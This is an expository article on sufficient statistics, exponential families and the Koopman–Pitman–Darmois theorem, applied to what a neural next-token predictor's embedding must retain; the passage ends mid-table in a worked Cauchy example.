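# What information a predictor must keep: sufficient statistics, exponential families and learned representations

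## Sufficient statistics, exponential families and neural predictors

A sufficient statistic is a function of a data set that keeps all the information in the data about a specified unknown. Someone who flips a coin a thousand times to estimate its bias can keep only the number of heads and lose nothing useful, as long as the flips are independent. The idea comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". He meant replacing more numbers than anyone can take in with a few that ideally hold all the relevant information.

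The idea also applies to machines that predict. Suppose a source produces data, such as coin flips, weather readings or English text, and a system predicts well what comes next. The system bases its predictions on an internal summary of the past data, and if that summary lacked something that mattered for the future, the predictions would be worse. So it may be possible to work out from the source alone what a good predictor has to keep, and then to look for it inside a trained neural network.

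### Parameters, likelihoods and sufficiency

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, and a parameter, written θ, picks out one member of the family. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability of the observed data x if θ is the true value, treated as a function of θ. A prior is a probability distribution over θ before the data are observed. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data.

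A statistic is anything calculated from the data alone, such as the average, the largest value, or even the whole data set. A statistic T(x) is sufficient for θ if the distribution of x given T(x) does not depend on θ. Suppose ten coin flips give three heads. Given that count, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/120, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. Someone who already knows the count therefore learns nothing more about the coin's bias from seeing the order.

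Checking a statistic directly against this definition is awkward, as Fisher admitted, because one must compare it with every other statistic. A theorem gives a shortcut. T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors:

p(x|θ) = h(x) · g(T(x), θ)

The factor h may depend on the data in any way but not on θ, and the other factor depends on the data only through T. The result is usually called the Fisher–Neyman factorization. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a chapter of MIT course notes, credits its first form to Jerzy Neyman in 1935. The general proof is largely due to Halmos and Savage (1949), in *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics*. Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, explains the result in Bayesian terms. Because h(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the posterior, the posterior given the full data equals the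 posterior given T(x), whatever the prior.

For n coin flips with k heads, the likelihood of the observed sequence is θ^k · (1−θ)^(n−k). Here h is 1, and the data enter only through k (n is known in advance). With three heads in ten flips and a prior that spreads probability evenly over θ, the posterior probability that the next flip lands heads is 1/3. Fisher thought such priors arbitrary. He pointed out that spreading probability evenly over a different scale, an angle whose sine is 2θ−1, gives a different posterior. The probability of heads on the next flip is then about 0.318. The two priors give different predictions, but both calculations use only the number of heads and the number of flips.

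The normal distribution, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, needs a little algebra. Multiply the densities of n independent observations and expand the squares, and the likelihood becomes

(σ√(2π))^(−n) · exp( −[Σxᵢ² − 2μΣxᵢ + nμ²] / 2σ² )

so the data enter through their sum and their sum of squares. The samples {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} both have sum 12 and sum of squares 62. They therefore have the same likelihood for every μ and σ, and no argument about μ or σ that accepts the normal model can tell them apart.

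If σ is known, the term with the squares contains no unknown parameters, so it can be moved into h, and the sum alone is sufficient for μ. If σ is unknown, the sample average is still the best-fitting value of μ, but Dudley notes that a confidence interval or a posterior for μ also needs the sum of squares.

How much information the average keeps also depends on which family the data come from. For a normal sample with known σ, it keeps all the information about the mean. Fisher gave a contrasting example, in which lines drawn at random through a point cross a straight line one unit away. The crossings cluster around a center, and their distribution looks roughly normal but has much heavier tails. The average of 100 crossings tends to be no closer to the center than a single crossing, though the median does improve as the sample grows.

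### Exponential families

Many of the standard distributions share one algebraic form, and in that form the sufficient statistic is plain to see. An exponential family is a set of distributions that one can write as

p(x|θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ) )

where η(θ) and T(x) are vectors of the same finite length and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. Taking logarithms leaves a base term (log h), a normalizing term (−A, which makes the probabilities total one) and a finite sum of products, each of a function of the parameter with a function of the data. The vector η is the natural parameter. By the factorization, the data functions in T make up a sufficient statistic.

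Blei (2016), in *The Exponential Family*, gives a method for putting a density in exponential-family form. One writes the density as the exponential of its logarithm and looks for terms in which a function of the parameter multiplies a function of the data. Terms that involve only the parameter go into A, and whatever remains must not involve the parameter. For example, a coin flip (a Bernoulli variable), with x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails, has probability θ^x · (1−θ)^(1−x). This equals exp( x·log(θ/(1−θ)) + log(1−θ) ), so the data function is x and the natural parameter is the log-odds of heads. For the normal distribution, expanding the square in the exponent gives two such products.

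| Distribution | Data functions T(x) | Natural parameter η | Normalizing term A | Base h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | x | log(θ/(1−θ)) | −log(1−θ) | 1 |
| Normal | x, x² | μ/σ², −1/(2σ²) | μ²/(2σ²) + log σ | 1/√(2π) |

With n independent observations the densities multiply, so the exponents add, and the sufficient statistic is the sum of T(xᵢ) over the sample. This sum is the number of heads for coin flips, where T(x) = x, and the sum and sum of squares for normal observations, where T(x) = (x, x²). The length of the summary does not depend on n, so two numbers are enough for ten normal observations or ten million. Learning then only requires keeping running totals. Blei shows that with a prior of matching form, adding ΣT(xᵢ) to one of the prior's parameters and n to another gives the posterior.

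Many distributions do not belong to exponential families. Blei lists Student's t, mixtures (where each observation comes from one of several distributions, but which one is not recorded) and hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and generates the data. The University of British Columbia's lecture slides, *Exponential families* (2025), add the Laplace distribution. They also state that only exponential families have a finite sufficient statistic. This is the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem without its conditions, and the claim is false without them. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives the standard exception. If observations are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is sufficient at any sample size, but the family is not exponential because the range of possible values depends on θ.

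### Measuring what a summary loses

A summary can also be nearly sufficient, in which case we want to know how much information it is missing. For example, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one that lands heads with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it.

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One flip carries 0.19 bits about which coin it is, and two flips together carry 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution p to a prediction q is the sum of p·log₂(p/q) over the possible outcomes, and it measures the average extra loss from predicting with q when p is true. Treating the three-in-four coin as fair adds 0.19 bits of loss per flip. The two figures of 0.19 agree because mutual information is itself an average divergence, from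 the prediction of someone who knows which coin it is to the prediction of someone who does not.

The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on the data can increase their information about an unknown. If two coin flips carry 0.33 bits about the coin's bias, the number of heads keeps all 0.33 bits, while the first flip alone keeps 0.19. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all of the data's information about the unknown under every prior.

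Losses of this kind can also be measured in extra observations. Fisher compared two ways of estimating the σ of a normal sample, one from the average size of the deviations and one from the average of their squares. Both converge to the right value as the sample grows, but the first needs about 14 percent more observations to be as precise as the second.

### Neural next-token predictors

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token given the tokens so far (the context). A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of a five-token prompt for which a good model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so a next-token predictor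 is implicitly a model of entire texts.

According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the standard design is the transformer. It looks up a vector for each token in a table, then passes the vectors through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running total at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back to it. The total is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers a network computes between input and output are called activations, and the states of the residual stream are the activations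 that matter most in what follows.

The last step turns a vector into probabilities. Call the context x and the vector that the network finally computes from it the embedding, f(x). (The vectors in the lookup table also go by the name of embeddings, but a table entry depends on one token, while f(x) depends on the whole context.) Each possible next token y has a vector of its own, the unembedding g(y), which has nothing to do with the factor g in the factorization. The output rule, in the notation of Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, is

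p(y|x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp( f(x)·g(y) ) over all tokens and makes the probabilities total one. Engineers call this a softmax and the scores f(x)·g(y) logits. If the vocabulary held only "Berlin", "Bonn" and "Paris", with scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities would come out at about 95, 5 and 0.6 percent. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so only differences between scores count.

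With the context x held fixed, the rule is an exponential family over next tokens, with g(y) as the data functions and log Z(x) as the normalizing term. The embedding f(x) plays the role of the natural parameter, not of the sufficient statistic. The rule restricts only the distribution of one token given its context, so it does not make text an exponential family in the sense of the coin and the bell curve, where one fixed unknown governs a growing sample. If f(x) counts as a sufficient statistic, it does so in a different role, as a function of the context from which one can compute the model's entire next-token distribution. Whether it also holds everything the context could reveal about the real next token depends on how good the model is.

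### What "must keep" depends on

Developers train these networks to maximize the log-probability of the tokens that actually come next. Minus that log-probability is the log loss, and a model's average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token distribution to the model's. If two contexts lead to the same embedding, they lead to the same prediction. If the true distributions after them differ, that prediction is wrong for at least one of them, which raises the average loss. For example, suppose two contexts are equally common, and heads follows one of them three times in four and the other once in four. The best single prediction for both is a 50 percent chance of heads, which adds an average of 0.19 bits to the loss per prediction. A predictor with no excess loss must therefore distinguish any two contexts it meets that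 have different next-token distributions.

"Must keep" is always relative to a target, a loss and a standard of accuracy, and changing any of them changes the answer.

The information f(x) must keep depends on the target. Suppose a full stop is nearly certain to come next in two contexts, one from a cookbook and one from a murder trial. For predicting only the next token, f(x) can be the same for both, although the sentences after the full stop will have little in common. A transformer can still predict those later sentences because, after the full stop is added to the context, its attention layers can draw on the activations at earlier positions. Fisher saw the same dependence in tables of recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, where one school of statisticians considered the proportion vaccinated relevant and others dismissed it.

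A sufficient statistic is enough for every loss, but a particular loss may require much less. *Sufficiency and Estimation* proves that for any decision rule based on the full data, there is a rule based on the sufficient statistic alone, possibly a randomized one, with the same expected loss whatever the truth. For example, if a coin lands heads three times in ten flips, the new rule puts three heads and seven tails in a random order and applies the original rule to that sequence. All orders with three heads were equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so the expected loss is the same. To see how a particular loss can require less, suppose the coin drawn from the bag of two has come up heads h times and tails t times in 100 flips. The odds that it is the heads-heavy coin are 3^(h−t) to 1, so stating the right probability for the next flip requires the difference h−t, which can take 101 values.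 Guessing the next flip correctly as often as possible requires only the sign of that difference.

Allowing a small error in the prediction also shrinks the summary. Once the difference reaches 10, the odds are 59,049 to 1, and a larger difference hardly changes the prediction. Suppose we calculate h−t from the full record, then report values above 10 as 10 and values below −10 as −10. The stated probability of heads is never off by more than 0.00001, and the summary has 11 possible values instead of 101.

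## Working out the smallest summary that a prediction needs

A data set usually has many sufficient statistics. For 100 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. So are the full record of flips and a pair of head counts, one for the first 50 flips and one for the last 50. The number of heads can be calculated from either of these, but it is not enough to recover them. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic. For the coin, it is the number of heads.

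To find such a summary, one decides what the data are for and then ignores every difference that has no bearing on it:

1. Name the target, meaning the unknown quantity or future event in question.
2. Name the loss, meaning the rule that scores the answers.
3. Work out the best answer for each possible data set, and group together all data sets that call for the same answer.
4. Give each group a label. The label is the summary.

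The label is enough because anyone who has it can look up the best answer. A coarser summary would merge groups, so data sets that need different answers would share a label. Any labels work as long as each group has a different one. With 100 flips, the number of heads, the number of tails and the proportion of heads all label the same groups, so all three are minimal.

### Estimating a parameter

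When the target is a parameter θ, the fullest answer is the posterior. Two data sets x and x′ give the same posterior under every prior exactly when their likelihoods are proportional, so that the ratio p(x|θ)/p(x′|θ) has the same value for every θ. Textbooks turn this into a test, the likelihood-ratio criterion: T is minimal sufficient if the ratio is constant in θ for exactly those pairs of data sets on which T takes the same value. The online textbook chapter *Minimal sufficient statistics* applies the test to coin flips. For two records of the same length with k and k′ heads, the ratio is

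(θ/(1−θ))^(k−k′)

and this is constant only if k = k′. Records with equal numbers of heads therefore form a group.

The posterior is itself a minimal sufficient statistic. To prove it for discrete data, take a prior π(θ) that gives every value of θ some weight. Bayes's rule, rearranged, states that

p(x|θ) = p(x) · π(θ|x) / π(θ)

The factor p(x) does not involve θ, and the rest depends on the data only through the posterior π(θ|x). This is a Fisher–Neyman factorization, so the posterior is sufficient. Now let S be any other sufficient statistic, with likelihood h(x) · g(S(x), θ). Since h(x) cancels from the posterior, what remains is

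π(θ|x) = π(θ) · g(S(x), θ) / Σ π(θ′) · g(S(x), θ′)

where the sum runs over all values θ′ of the parameter. The data appear on the right only as S(x). Anyone who has S(x) can therefore calculate the posterior, whichever sufficient statistic S happens to be.

Wang and Dai (2026) point out in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* that "minimal" refers to information, not storage space. For a fixed number of coin flips, the posterior for the coin's bias is a curve and the number of heads is an integer, but they carry the same information because each determines the other. If records can differ in length, the summary must also include the number of flips. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, therefore summarize a coin record by the number of flips and the number of heads.

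The smallest summary also depends on which values of θ are possible. For the bag with one heads-heavy and one tails-heavy coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails is enough, however many flips there were. If the coin could have any bias, the difference is no longer enough. A difference of one could come from a single head, which is weak evidence about the bias, or from 51 heads and 50 tails, which suggest a nearly fair coin.

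### A flaw in the textbook test

The likelihood-ratio criterion, as several standard textbooks state it, is false for continuous data. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026) give a counterexample in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*. It uses the fact that changing a density's height at a single point changes no probability, because probabilities are areas or volumes under the density.

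The criterion can give the wrong answer if densities are changed at single points. For two or more normal observations with unknown mean θ and σ = 1, the sum is sufficient. For each θ, we can choose one possible sample and set the density there to zero. This leaves every distribution unchanged, because a single point has probability zero. We can also make these choices so that every possible sample is chosen for at least one θ, because a line has as many points as a plane or any higher-dimensional space. Then for any two different samples x and y, there is a θ at which the density is zero at y and positive at x, so no positive constant relates the two densities at every θ. By the criterion, no two samples belong together and the whole sample is minimal sufficient. This is wrong because a minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any sufficient statistic, and the individual observations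 can't be recovered from their sum.

The usual proof of the criterion wrongly assumes that the factorization is exact at every point. For densities, it holds only outside a set of probability zero. Discrete data avoid this problem because each possible value has positive probability, and *Minimal sufficient statistics* proves the criterion only for the discrete case. Tokens are discrete, so the criterion can be used for text without modification.

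Cavalcante and Patriota repair the test as follows, for any ordinary space of numerical data:

1. Show that T is sufficient, for example by factorization.
2. Choose a countable list of values of θ, such as the rational numbers.
3. Show that if one sample's density is the same positive multiple of another's at every θ on the list, then T has the same value for both samples.

If all this succeeds, T is minimal sufficient. The list has to be countable because the density for each θ may take arbitrary values on some set of probability zero. The union of countably many such sets still has probability zero, but uncountably many can cover every possible sample, as they do in the counterexample. The repaired test gives the right answer even with the altered densities. If two different samples have proportional densities at every rational θ, neither can be the pick for any rational θ, and it follows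 by ordinary algebra that their sums are equal.

The same test applies to observations spread uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ. If two samples have different largest values, some rational θ lies between those values. At that θ, only the sample with the smaller maximum is possible, so their densities are not proportional. The largest observation is therefore minimal sufficient.

A minimal summary can still be large. Fisher's crossings, made by random lines through a point one unit from a straight line, follow a Cauchy distribution. Its density varies continuously with the unknown center θ, and Cavalcante and Patriota prove that the original criterion is valid under a condition of this kind. One over the likelihood is a polynomial in θ with complex roots xⱼ ± i, one pair for each observation xⱼ. If two samples have proportional likelihoods, their polynomials have the same roots, so the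 samples contain the same observations, possibly in a different order. The minimal summary is therefore the whole sorted sample. The online notebook *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic "necessary" if it can be calculated from any sufficient statistic. The best-fitting value of θ is generally necessary in this sense, but for the crossings this single number is not sufficient.

The minimal summary can contain more numbers than there are unknowns. Suppose that a measuring instrument has normal errors whose standard deviation is proportional to the true value θ, with a known constant of proportionality. Only θ is unknown, but the minimal summary consists of both the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares. This follows from a result by Cavalcante and Patriota, who prove that the data functions in an exponential family are minimal sufficient if every weighted sum of the natural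 parameters varies with θ, except when all the weights are zero. Here the natural parameters are multiples of 1/θ and 1/θ², which meet this condition.

### Predicting an outcome, and how the loss changes the answer

A predictor's target is usually a future observation Y rather than a parameter. If the answer has to be the full distribution of Y, the procedure groups all data sets x that have the same p(Y|x). Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, gives a self-contained proof that this grouping is minimal sufficient, and Wang and Dai prove the same in a setting where sender and receiver share some context. The core of the argument is that if a summary W loses no information about Y, then the distribution of Y given W(x) equals the distribution given x, so W(x) determines p(Y|x).

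Domb also concludes that a summary that loses nothing must carry at least as many bits about the data as the group label does. For example, suppose there are four equally common contexts, two followed by heads three times in four and two followed by heads one time in four. The label carries one bit. Recording the context itself takes two bits, one of which is useless for the prediction. Domb's other conclusion about size is that if Y has K possible outcomes, the summary never needs more than K−1 numbers, because the K probabilities must total one. For next-token prediction, this limit holds however long the context is.

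Many losses require less than the full distribution. Suppose a commuter wants to know how many of two trains will be late, and the available data show which of three kinds of morning it is. The probabilities of zero, one and two late trains are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on mornings of kind A, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on kind B, and 0, 0.6 and 0.4 on kind C.

| Loss | Best answer | Answers for A, B, C | Groups |
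|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one) | Likeliest number | 1, 1, 1 | All together |
| Squared error | Mean number | 1, 1, 1.4 | A with B; C alone |
| Log loss | Whole distribution | All different | Each alone |

Under zero-one loss the commuter needs no data, but under log loss the summary must record which kind of morning it is. For a yes-or-no event, squared error and log loss require the same summary, because the probability of yes is also the mean of a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

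*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) turns this dependence on the loss into a general definition. A summary is Bayes-sufficient, for a given distribution and loss, if some rule that uses only the summary gives a best answer with probability one. Sevetlidis gives an elementary proof that this holds exactly when at least one optimal predictor factors through the summary, meaning that one can calculate its answers from the summary alone. When several answers tie for best, other optimal predictors may not factor through the summary.

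With the bag of two coins, the best guess for the next flip is whichever side leads in the record. If heads and tails are tied, both guesses are equally good, so a summary can group tied records with either those where heads leads or those where tails leads. This gives two different one-bit summaries. Both are Bayes-sufficient, neither can be made coarser without losing that property, and neither can be calculated from the other, so there is no single smallest summary under this loss. Log loss avoids this problem because its only best answer is the true distribution.

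Adding information to a Bayes-sufficient summary leaves it Bayes-sufficient. Optimal performance therefore requires a predictor to keep a minimum of information but doesn't limit how much more it keeps. Sevetlidis similarly points out that a network's answers do not determine its internal representation, since adding a coordinate that the output never uses changes none of the answers.

### The argument about embeddings

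An ideal language model must keep all the information that determines the next-token distribution. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) uses this to work out what the embedding f(x) should contain. If the prediction is perfect, the next token has the same distribution given f(x) as given the whole context x. The paper calls any summary with this property a predictive sufficient statistic and describes three kinds of source for which we can say what such a summary would look like.

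A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a parameter θ from a prior and then generated each observation independently given θ. The embedding should then hold a sufficient statistic for θ, such as the number of observations, their sum and their sum of squares for normal data.

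For a source with a hidden state z, such as a hidden Markov model, the next observation's distribution is

p(next|x) = Σ p(next|z) · p(z|x)

where the sum runs over the possible next states z. The past enters only through p(z|x), the distribution over the next state, so that distribution is all the embedding needs.

In the remaining kind of source, every observation comes from one hypothesis in a discrete set, such as one coin from a bag. The same formula applies with hypotheses in place of states, and the posterior over hypotheses is enough for prediction. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, journal version) extends the approach to the mix of topics in a document, because the full predictive sufficient statistic is hard to identify for real text.

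The argument assumes, among other things, that the model predicts perfectly, but a real model's next-token distribution may differ from the true one.

De Finetti's theorem needs a sequence that could go on forever. Bernardo and Smith's three-observation counterexample amounts to drawing every card, without replacement, from a pack of two black cards and one red. All three orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no θ, and no mixture of values of θ, makes independent draws produce exactly two black cards every time.

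The formulas for hidden states and hypotheses show that an embedding could need only the posterior, but not that it must contain the posterior. Zhang and colleagues expect that any latent structure which makes the next word independent of the previous words should be recoverable from a language model's embedding. However, the complete context trivially meets this condition, and an optimal embedding need not contain it. An ideal embedding must still determine the next-token distribution, and therefore anything that can be calculated from that distribution.

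Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that, for exchangeable data, the embedding of a perfect next-token predictor is a sufficient statistic in the ordinary sense. Their proof cites Bernardo and Smith for the equivalence of predictive and ordinary sufficiency. The most serious difficulty is that Bernardo and Smith define predictive sufficiency by the prediction of every set of future observations, while Zhang and colleagues define it by the prediction of the next observation only.

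### The next step and the whole future

Suppose a bag holds three coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws one at random and flips it repeatedly.

| Record so far | Posterior for the three coins | Next flip heads | Next two flips both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.310 |
| One head, one tail | 0.281, 0.439, 0.281 | 0.5 | 0.301 |

Seeing a head and a tail makes the fair coin more likely and the two biased coins less likely by equal amounts. These changes cancel out in the probability that the next flip is heads, but they lower the probability that the next two flips are both heads, because two heads in a row are most likely with the coin biased toward heads. A summary can be the same for both records if it is used to predict only one flip, but it must be different for each if it is used to predict two.

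The two records differ in length, and one could argue that a summary should include the length anyway. For coins, the number of heads can then be recovered from the length and the next-flip probability, because among records of equal length, more heads always means a higher probability of heads next.

The proposition as stated is false when there are more than two outcomes, even for records of equal length. Suppose there are four twelve-sided dice. One has 1 red face, 1 blue and 10 white, another has 6 red and 6 white, another has 6 blue and 6 white, and the last is all white. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. If the rolls come up red and then blue, the die must be the one with all three colors, so the next roll is white with probability 10/12 and red or blue with probability 1/12 each. If both rolls come up white, all four dice are still possible, with weights in the proportions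 25, 9, 9 and 36. Averaging over them gives the same probabilities for the next roll. Yet the chance that the next two rolls are both white is 0.694 after red and blue and 0.732 after two whites. A perfect next-roll predictor could therefore give these two records the same embedding, and that embedding would not be sufficient for which die was picked.

For a recurrent network, however, perfect next-step prediction is in theory enough to predict the whole future. Such a network keeps a state b and, on each new observation, computes the next state from b and that observation alone. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) explains why this is enough. The probability of any future sequence is a product of next-step probabilities, and each of those depends only on a state that the network can compute from b and the intervening observations. With the three coins,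 suppose the next flip lands heads. The probability of another head is then 0.62 if there were no earlier flips and 0.601 if there were a head and a tail. A recurrent network that had the same state after both records would give the same probability after that head in both cases, so at least one would be wrong.

A transformer's final vector need not hold everything required to predict all later tokens, because the attention layers can look back at earlier positions when the model predicts them. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some distribution, there is a next-token predictor whose final vector is not enough to predict the whole future. It also proves a similar result for models that predict a fixed number of tokens at once. Both theorems show that this can happen, but not how often trained transformers leave such information out.

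Wang and Dai use a simple example to show why looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not solve the problem. A source emits a random bit, then k unrelated random bits, then the original bit again. Right after the original bit, the smallest summary for predicting the next k bits is empty. One step later, the repeated bit falls within the next k, and a predictor that has kept only the summary cannot predict it. Wang and Dai also prove that if the target is the entire future, the minimal summary can always be updated from its old value and the new observation. How to find this summary is easiest to see for sources with hidden states, where the summary is called a belief state or causal state.

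Training on next-step prediction can fall short even where it is enough in theory. According to *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, the last few observations in a physically realistic environment nearly determine the next one, so the longer-term summary receives almost no training signal. The paper's remedy is to train on predictions of the more distant future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. In an ordinary transformer, searching only f(x) could miss information about the distant future that the network holds elsewhere.

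## Checking whether the summary can stay the same size as data accumulate

Two numbers can summarize any amount of normal data, but the smallest summary of Fisher's crossings is the whole sorted sample. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem explains this difference by showing that, under conditions both examples meet, a summary can stay the same size as data accumulate only if the data come from an exponential family.

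### What the theorem requires

In an exponential family, the sum of the data functions is a sufficient statistic of fixed size for any number of independent observations. The theorem is the converse. In the form that Dudley proves, it concerns a sufficient statistic T that reduces n observations to D numbers, where D is smaller than n. The family must then be exponential, with at most D data functions, if these conditions hold:

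- The observations are independent and share one distribution.
- Every density in the family is positive on the same range of values, and this range has no gaps.
- The densities are continuous. If D is greater than one, they also have continuous and bounded derivatives, although a few kinks do no harm when each observation is a single number.
- T is continuous, so a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the summary.
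- The factorization of the likelihood holds at every possible sample, not only outside a set of probability zero.

Many statements of the theorem assume a summary that stays the same size at every n, but this version requires checking only one sample size. If two numbers are sufficient for three observations, the family is exponential, and two numbers are also sufficient for three million. If the family is not exponential, a continuous summary of n observations needs at least n numbers. Under these conditions, the size of the smallest sufficient summary cannot grow at an intermediate rate, such as the square root of n.

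Authors often state the theorem without all its conditions. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys's classic textbook of Bayesian statistics leaves out the requirement of a fixed range, although the same book discusses the uniform distribution, the standard exception.

### The papers of 1934 to 1936

Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, reviews the original papers one by one. Fisher came close to the theorem in 1934. He used the equation for the best-fitting parameter value to derive the form that the likelihood of a whole sample must have if a single sufficient statistic exists. The exponential form for one observation follows easily from this, but Fisher did not single it out. Dudley gives Fisher more credit, attributing to him the claim that a reduction of the data at even one sample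 size forces the family to be exponential.

Georges Darmois was the first to publish the form explicitly. His note of less than two pages, presented to the French Academy of Sciences on April 8, 1935, covers the cases of one and several parameters. It contains no proof and no conditions on the functions involved.

Bernard Koopman had sent *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* to the American Mathematical Society three weeks earlier, though it was not published until 1936. His rigorous proof assumes that the statistics are continuous and that the density is analytic, meaning that a power series in the data and the parameters equals it near each point. He wrote the argument out for two parameters and three observations. Its central step is to show that a matrix of derivatives cannot have full rank, and the proof below uses the same idea.

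Edwin Pitman's paper, published in December 1936, is less formal but also covers cases where one parameter needs several statistics and distributions whose range depends on the parameter. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), both Koopman and Pitman assumed a density that is differentiable in the parameter as well as in the data. Later proofs do not need smoothness in the parameter.

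### Proof of the smooth case

Suppose each observation is a single number from an interval, and each density is positive there with a continuous derivative. Suppose also that a continuous sufficient statistic G reduces n observations to D numbers, with D smaller than n. Choose a reference value θ₀ and define

r_θ(x) = log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ₀)

This log-likelihood ratio is the evidence that one observation gives for θ over θ₀. The observations are independent, so their likelihoods multiply and their log ratios add. The factor h in the factorization cancels from the ratio, which leaves

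r_θ(x₁) + … + r_θ(xₙ) = F_θ( G(x₁, …, xₙ) )

for some function F_θ. The total evidence therefore depends on the data only through the D numbers in G. If n is larger than D+1, we can hold the surplus observations fixed. What remains is a continuous D-number summary of D+1 observations, so it is enough to prove the case n = D+1.

We choose D+1 parameter values θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each of which gives one total. These D+1 totals are functions of the D+1 observations, so their Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is square. Only one term of total j contains xᵢ, so the entry in row j and column i is r′_θⱼ(xᵢ), where the prime means the derivative with respect to x.

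The summary limits the rank of this table. If the functions F and G are smooth, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a matrix with D columns times a matrix with D rows, so its rank is at most D and its determinant is zero.

The determinant must be zero even without that smoothness. If it were nonzero at some sample, the inverse function theorem would make the map from observations to totals one-to-one near that sample. Since the totals can be calculated from G, G would be one-to-one there too. This is impossible, because no continuous map takes an open region of D+1 dimensions one-to-one into D dimensions.

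The determinant is thus zero for every choice of D+1 parameter values and D+1 observations. Let m be the largest number for which some m parameter values and some m points give a determinant other than zero, so that m is at most D. Keep those values and points, and add any further parameter value θ and any further point x. The enlarged determinant is zero. Expanding it along the column for x and solving for r′_θ(x) gives

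r′_θ(x) = c₁(θ)·r′_θ₁(x) + … + cₘ(θ)·r′_θₘ(x)

The coefficients depend on θ and on the m points that we kept, but not on x. However many values θ can take, the derivatives of the log ratios therefore span only m dimensions. Integrating from a fixed point up to x, then taking exponentials, gives

p(x|θ) = p(x|θ₀) · exp( c₁(θ)·r_θ₁(x) + … + cₘ(θ)·r_θₘ(x) − A(θ) )

where A(θ) collects the constants of integration. This is an exponential family with at most D data functions, and the data functions are themselves log-likelihood ratios.

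A gap in the range would matter at the last step, because the constant of integration could differ on the two sides. In Dudley's example, every observation lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter sets the slope of the log-density within each piece, and another sets the probability of the lower piece. For two observations, the sum alone is sufficient for both parameters. A sum below 2 means both observations came from the lower piece, a sum between 2 and 4 means one came from each, and a sum above 4 means both came from the upper piece. Yet the family needs two data functions, x and an indicator of the piece. Spreading the pieces farther apart can make a single number sufficient for any chosen sample size.

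### A test to run on a model

The proof gives a procedure for any smooth model of independent numerical observations:

1. Check that the range of possible values is the same for every θ and has no gaps.
2. Write down r_θ(x) and differentiate it with respect to x.
3. Count how many linearly independent functions of x the result contains as θ varies.

If the count is m, integrating those m functions and summing each one over the sample gives a summary that is sufficient at any sample size. If the count has no limit, a continuous summary is sufficient only if it has at least as many numbers as the sample. D numbers are too few if some D+1 parameter values and D+1 data values give a table of derivatives with a nonzero determinant.

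For the normal distribution with unknown μ and σ, take μ = 0 and σ = 1 as the reference. The derivative is

r′(x) = (1 − 1/σ²)·x + μ/σ²

This contains two functions of x, namely x itself and the constant 1. Their integrals are x²/2 and x, so the test recovers the sum of squares and the sum.

The size of the summary depends on the number of functions in the derivative, not the number of parameters. For the measuring instrument whose errors grow in proportion to the true value, σ is a multiple of μ, but the derivative still contains both x and 1, so one unknown needs two numbers. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) describes the theorem as showing that only exponential families can have a sufficient statistic with as many numbers as θ, but belonging to an exponential family does not guarantee one that small.

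Fisher's crossings follow a Cauchy distribution with unknown center θ. With a center of 0 as the reference, the derivative is

r′_θ(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) − 2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²)

Three centers and three data values give this table:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
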